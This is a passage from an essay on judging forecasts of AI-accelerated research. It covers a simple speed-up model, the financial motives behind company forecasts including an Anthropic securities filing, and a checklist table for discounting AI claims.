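If AI works 100 times as fast as people, research goes about 5 times as fast when people must still do 20 per cent of the work, 9 times when they must do 10 per cent, and 17 times when they must do 5 per cent. Nobody knows the right share. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before comes from a period when people were still directing the research.

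In this simple model, halving the human share less than doubles the speed. That is a much weaker dependence than the one Kidder found for coupling efficiency, though it would be stronger if each improvement in AI also sped up the next one. The claim resembles the fusion forecasts mainly because nobody has tried the conditions it describes.

In a note on Anthropic's chart of how much work it has automated, Narayanan allows that AI may soon overcome its weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he expects people to keep the tasks that are hardest to specify. He also warns that individual researchers can become more productive while their field slows down, especially if they all use similar models and so have similar ideas.

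### Forecasts from companies that need money

AI companies need investors to believe in rapid progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised tens of billions of dollars, much of it for computing power that would be hard to justify if progress stalled.

Spending on this scale suggests that the companies believe their own forecasts, though much of the money at risk belongs to other people.

Companies can be more careful in securities filings than in interviews, because investors can sue over misleading filings. In its amended S-1, a document for prospective shareholders, Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on "what we have observed from current models". The filing therefore makes clear that part of the claim is a forecast. But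 companies can also be incautious in formal documents, as KMS was in its report to shareholders.

Companies that buy AI can also gain by exaggerating its effects. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial trouble. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year said that it had.

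A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records also take the boldest claims seriously. By Todd's count, company leaders' recent short-range forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are turning their essay into a book. A forecaster's need for money is a good reason to ask for evidence, but when the evidence is available, there is little reason to discount the forecast heavily because of that need.

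### A checklist for AI claims

A reader can check any AI claim for each of the four features separately. If the evidence in the right-hand column exists for a feature, that feature is no longer a reason to discount the claim.

| Feature of the claim | Evidence that would remove the reason for a discount |
|---|---|
| It covers conditions that nobody has tried | Results under those conditions, such as full-length jobs without supervision, or research projects in which people set only the goal |
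| It depends steeply on a quantity that nobody has measured | A measurement of that quantity, such as the error rate over many repeated tries, and a range of dates wide enough to cover the remaining uncertainty |
| It assumes ideal conditions | Results from ordinary use, with incomplete instructions, unselected tasks and finished work that customers accept |
| It comes from someone who needs money | A similar forecast from people with no stake who have seen the data, or a good record on the forecaster's earlier dated predictions |
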